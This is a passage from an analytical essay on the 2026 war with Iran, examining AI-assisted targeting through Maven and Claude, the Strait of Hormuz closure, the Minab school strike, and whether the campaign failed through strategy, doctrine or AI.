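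A plan can fail slowly without crossing any limit. Losing three trucks a night would never trigger the rule, but after two weeks the losses would total 42, more trucks than the task force has. The plan therefore also needs review dates, when the staff asks whether it is working even if nothing is visibly wrong.

Someone must also have authority to act on the sign. At Sedan, General Lafontaine spent much of a night seeking permission. The commander should therefore say beforehand who may drop the aid's plan and when. Before anyone asks the aid for a replacement, the staff should work out which assumption failed, because the new plan may depend on it too.

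### AI in the opening weeks

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the strikes killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets that day. They say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

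Accounts of the following weeks differ slightly. O'Connor reports that the number of targets struck had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, while Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes over 38 days. The longer period fits the ceasefire of 7 April and gives an average of about 340 strikes a day. Targets and strikes also differ, since a force may hit one target several times.

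Both accounts describe software that found and ranked targets, but neither reports that Maven or Claude proposed the campaign or compared it with other courses of action. The war is therefore better evidence about how leaders check a plan that AI helps them carry out quickly than about planning aids built on doctrine.

### Counting strikes and counting ships

Iran responded by restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil moved. Ships had passed freely before the war, so reopening the strait became an aim only because of the war.

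The two kinds of measure diverged within weeks. In March, according to Gulf News' *IRGC shooting at transiting ships*, US forces had sunk or damaged 140 Iranian vessels, but threats had effectively shut the Strait of Hormuz. On 14 May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told senators that the campaign had met all its objectives for degrading Iran's military. CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened* (2026) gives many of his figures.

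| Subject | What US forces reported doing | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and drones | Over 1,450 strikes on weapons factories; more than 85% of the missile, drone and naval industry damaged or destroyed | Press reports that Iran kept half to 70% of its ballistic missiles; Cooper called the 70% figure wrong but gave no other |
| Mines and shipping | More than 90% of about 8,000 naval mines destroyed | Strait still contested in May and in December |
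| Nuclear programme | Not on Cooper's list of objectives | Iran still had its nuclear material in May |

Bloomberg Government's *US Destroyed Most of Iran’s Sea Mines, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) points out that Cooper's written statement did not address Iran's continued control of the strait. The statement also did not distinguish mines laid in the water from mines in storage. Even if the count is right, up to 800 mines could remain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy said one tanker caught fire after hitting a mine north of Oman's Musandam peninsula, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Three oil tankers sink in Hormuz*.

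In the hearing, Cooper came close to identifying the assumption that had failed. He said that Iran's ability to stop commerce was much weaker, "but their voice is very loud", and that shippers and insurers were listening. Counting destroyed weapons measures progress towards an open strait only if ships return as Iran's arsenal shrinks. Shipowners decide by the risk to one ship, which rises as fewer others sail, so once most ships stay away, even a small remaining force can keep them away. If Iran can hit one ship a week, for example, it hits roughly one crossing in a thousand at the prewar rate of about 138 ships a day, but about one in sixty at 6 percent of that rate.

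Some indicators were also ambiguous. In March, Iran was launching drones and missiles one or two at a time, down from dozens earlier, and Cooper took this as a sign of desperation, according to JNS's *Iranian shift in strategy indicates desperation says CENTCOM chief*. But an enemy saving missiles for a long war would also fire fewer of them. A staff should look for evidence that distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the enemy still brings loaded launchers out of cover, and draw no conclusion until it has some.

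### The July review

After weeks of shaky ceasefire, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June, and ships cautiously returned. But Al-Monitor's *US strikes Iran after Hormuz attacks, Tehran threatens response* (2026) reports that US forces struck again in July after attacks on three commercial vessels. By 16 July, according to McIntyre's *US is bombing Iran at the heaviest rate* (2026), they were bombing at the heaviest rate since the start of the war.

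About a week later Cooper advised stopping the strikes. According to two unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), he argued that two weeks of strikes had significantly weakened Iran's ability to attack ships and had mostly exhausted the designated targets. He saw no point in continuing unless the president returned to major combat. Trump paused the strikes on 24 July, partly because of this advice. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs had also warned of a shortage of air-defence interceptors.

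O'Connor describes the exhausted list as covering targets in Iran generally, but according to Axios, it was for the July bombing around Hormuz. The military still had 20 percent of its designated targets for Operation Epic Fury, the main campaign, left to strike, and Cooper named striking them as a possible next step.

Cooper's advice is a good example of a review. An exhausted target list is a measure of performance, and a commander could have responded by asking for a longer list, which AI can supply quickly. Cooper instead asked what more bombing would achieve. In *Squinting at the Iran Decision Brief*, the naval commentator cdrsalamander calls this part of a commander's estimate, which should change as the facts change. Nothing public shows whether Central Command had set a limit or a review date before the strikes began.

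The benefit didn't last either. *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that traffic was close to a standstill three weeks after the pause, following attacks on two more ships. By the end of August, US officials were considering limited strikes to stop Iran rebuilding the radar and missiles it used against ships (Axios, *Trump weighing limited strikes against Iran to curb Hormuz attacks*, 2026). *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (ABC News, 2026) found that reported attacks in October and November exceeded those of any other month of the war.

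The US naval blockade of Iran could be a way of forcing a settlement, but it depends on the assumption that Iran will give way before Washington does. A US intelligence analysis in May concluded that Iran could hold out for months, according to The Citizen's *US, Iran no closer to ending war as Gulf clashes flare* (2026). In August the United States said it could keep the blockade up indefinitely, which addresses American endurance but not the analysts' question about how long Iran could hold out.

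In early December, ships with their transponders on made about eight crossings of the Strait of Hormuz a day, 6 percent of the prewar level, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). Some ships may cross with transponders off, so actual traffic is probably higher. There is still no settlement. According to *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington's biggest dilemma* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran wants Washington to accept seven conditions and presents its restrictions as self-defence.

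### Speed, success and saved aircraft

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, targeting systems produce as many high-value targets as possible but don't assess whether more strikes bring success. The gap between mines destroyed and ships crossing supports him. But he doesn't show that the leaders' confidence came from AI, and American bombing campaigns in Vietnam disappointed their planners without AI.

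John Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, puts more of the blame on how the US Air Force thinks about war. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026), he argues that strategic air power failed yet again and that the service is obsessed with tempo. He calculates that at about 500 targets a day, each would get just under three minutes of thought, which assumes people examined them one after another. Many analysts can work at once, and they may have studied some targets long before the war, so the figure is a poor guide to the time anyone spent. He also makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on this figure, which is that a faster process leaves less time for doubt unless the force adds reviewers.

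Commanders describe the same speed as an advantage. In March Cooper said that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". According to *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), Lieutenant General Michael Conley of Air Force Special Operations Command said in May that his people used AI to convert top-secret intelligence about threats to a lower classification and get it into cockpits in two or three seconds. This took 20 to 30 minutes by hand.

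Conley said he had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft. He didn't publish the data, and any estimate of aircraft saved depends on how many would have been lost otherwise. The claim is still plausible, because a warning about a missile battery is far more useful to a crew before they reach it than half an hour later. It is also compatible with Feldstein's criticism, since faster warnings can protect aircraft even in a campaign that isn't achieving its purpose.

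### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Three missiles hit the compound in quick succession, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. O'Connor puts the number of dead at 156, including 120 children, while Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

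The school stood less than a hundred yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation. Livingstone reports that Amnesty International found from satellite images that the school had been inside the military perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. According to CBS News, a preliminary American assessment found that the United States was probably responsible but hadn't deliberately targeted a school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment also found that US intelligence maps didn't show the building had been converted to civilian use. The association mentions an AI-generated target list but says AI's part in the deaths is unclear. O'Connor cites media reports of ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

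If the preliminary account is right, outdated data caused the failure at Minab. The staff believed the building was military because their map was ten years out of date, which doesn't make the rule for attacking military sites unsound. Fresher data would have helped, and so would software that held back any target without a recent image, but improving the aid's doctrine would not have.

A hidden assumption may still have contributed. If the targeting procedure relied on somebody rechecking old entries before a strike, it depended on reviewers having enough time, and a thousand targets in a day could have left them too little. Arquilla believes nobody checked the latest satellite feeds. To settle the matter, investigators would have to disclose when someone last reviewed the entry, whether the procedure required a recheck, and how long the reviewers had. If the procedure required a check and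 someone skipped it, the fault was in execution.

Larry Lewis, who founded the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI that copies existing practice can speed up such errors. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

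Some evidence suggests that this checking was limited. In May senators asked Cooper about a *New York Times* report that 22 schools had been hit. He said there was no indication that the report was accurate, then acknowledged that the military hadn't investigated those incidents. If all 22 were separate American errors, they would amount to about one in every 590 strikes. Some may have been Israeli strikes or not errors at all, which only an investigation could establish. Human Rights Watch's *Americans deserve answers about civilian casualties in Iran* (2026) adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had weakened or sidelined work on reducing civilian harm, which makes the military less likely to correct itself.

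Human approval doesn't replace such checks, because an officer who approves a target using the same outdated map as the software will make the same mistake. Witnesses told Congress in September that approval alone may not give people control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Doctrine, strategy, politics or AI

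The public record best supports a failure of strategy. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) lists Trump's aims, which ranged from destroying Iran's missile capabilities to ensuring it could never have a nuclear weapon. According to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, Cooper's list of objectives in May left out the nuclear programme, though Trump called it the only thing that mattered. A commander and a president who measure success by different aims can disagree about whether a campaign has worked even if both read the results correctly. Neither set of aims, as reported, included a way to make ships return.

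The results of the military plan are hard to separate from political decisions. The president chose the aims, ordered the pauses and decides which terms to accept, and Cooper told senators that opening the strait by force was a decision for policymakers. There may therefore have been military options that leaders had good reasons not to use, and it would be unfair to count every result of that restraint as a failure of the plan.

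Doctrine may also have contributed, but the case for that is weaker. Relying on the destruction of weapons to reopen a shipping lane looks like a rule with a hidden assumption, and events since March suggest the assumption was false. But nobody outside the government knows whether American planners made it, and they may have expected the closure and accepted the risk. A defender of the air campaign can also point to the 20 percent of targets that were not struck. No other method has yet reopened the strait, so the campaign cannot be compared with one that worked.

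O'Connor's article is more cautious about AI than its headline. Former officials told him that the systems largely performed as programmed. That is consistent with the danger that an aid does exactly what its users ask while the campaign fails, but it isn't evidence that doctrine inside the software caused the failure. AI probably increased the number of targets the military could strike in a day and may have increased the number of mistakes, but no public evidence shows that it chose the strategy.

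Several undisclosed records could change these judgments:

- the campaign plan and its written assumptions about Hormuz
- the instructions and doctrine that Maven and Claude received, and what they recommended
- Central Command's measures of effectiveness, with any limits it set in advance
- the full Minab investigation, and a count of other targeting errors
- Conley's data on saved aircraft

The written assumptions would help most. If they included a prediction that merchant ships would return once Iran had lost most of its weapons, the planners could test it, and by the end of March they had reason to doubt it. If the plan didn't mention merchant ships, the omission came before anyone selected a target, and a faster or more accurate targeting system could not have corrected it.
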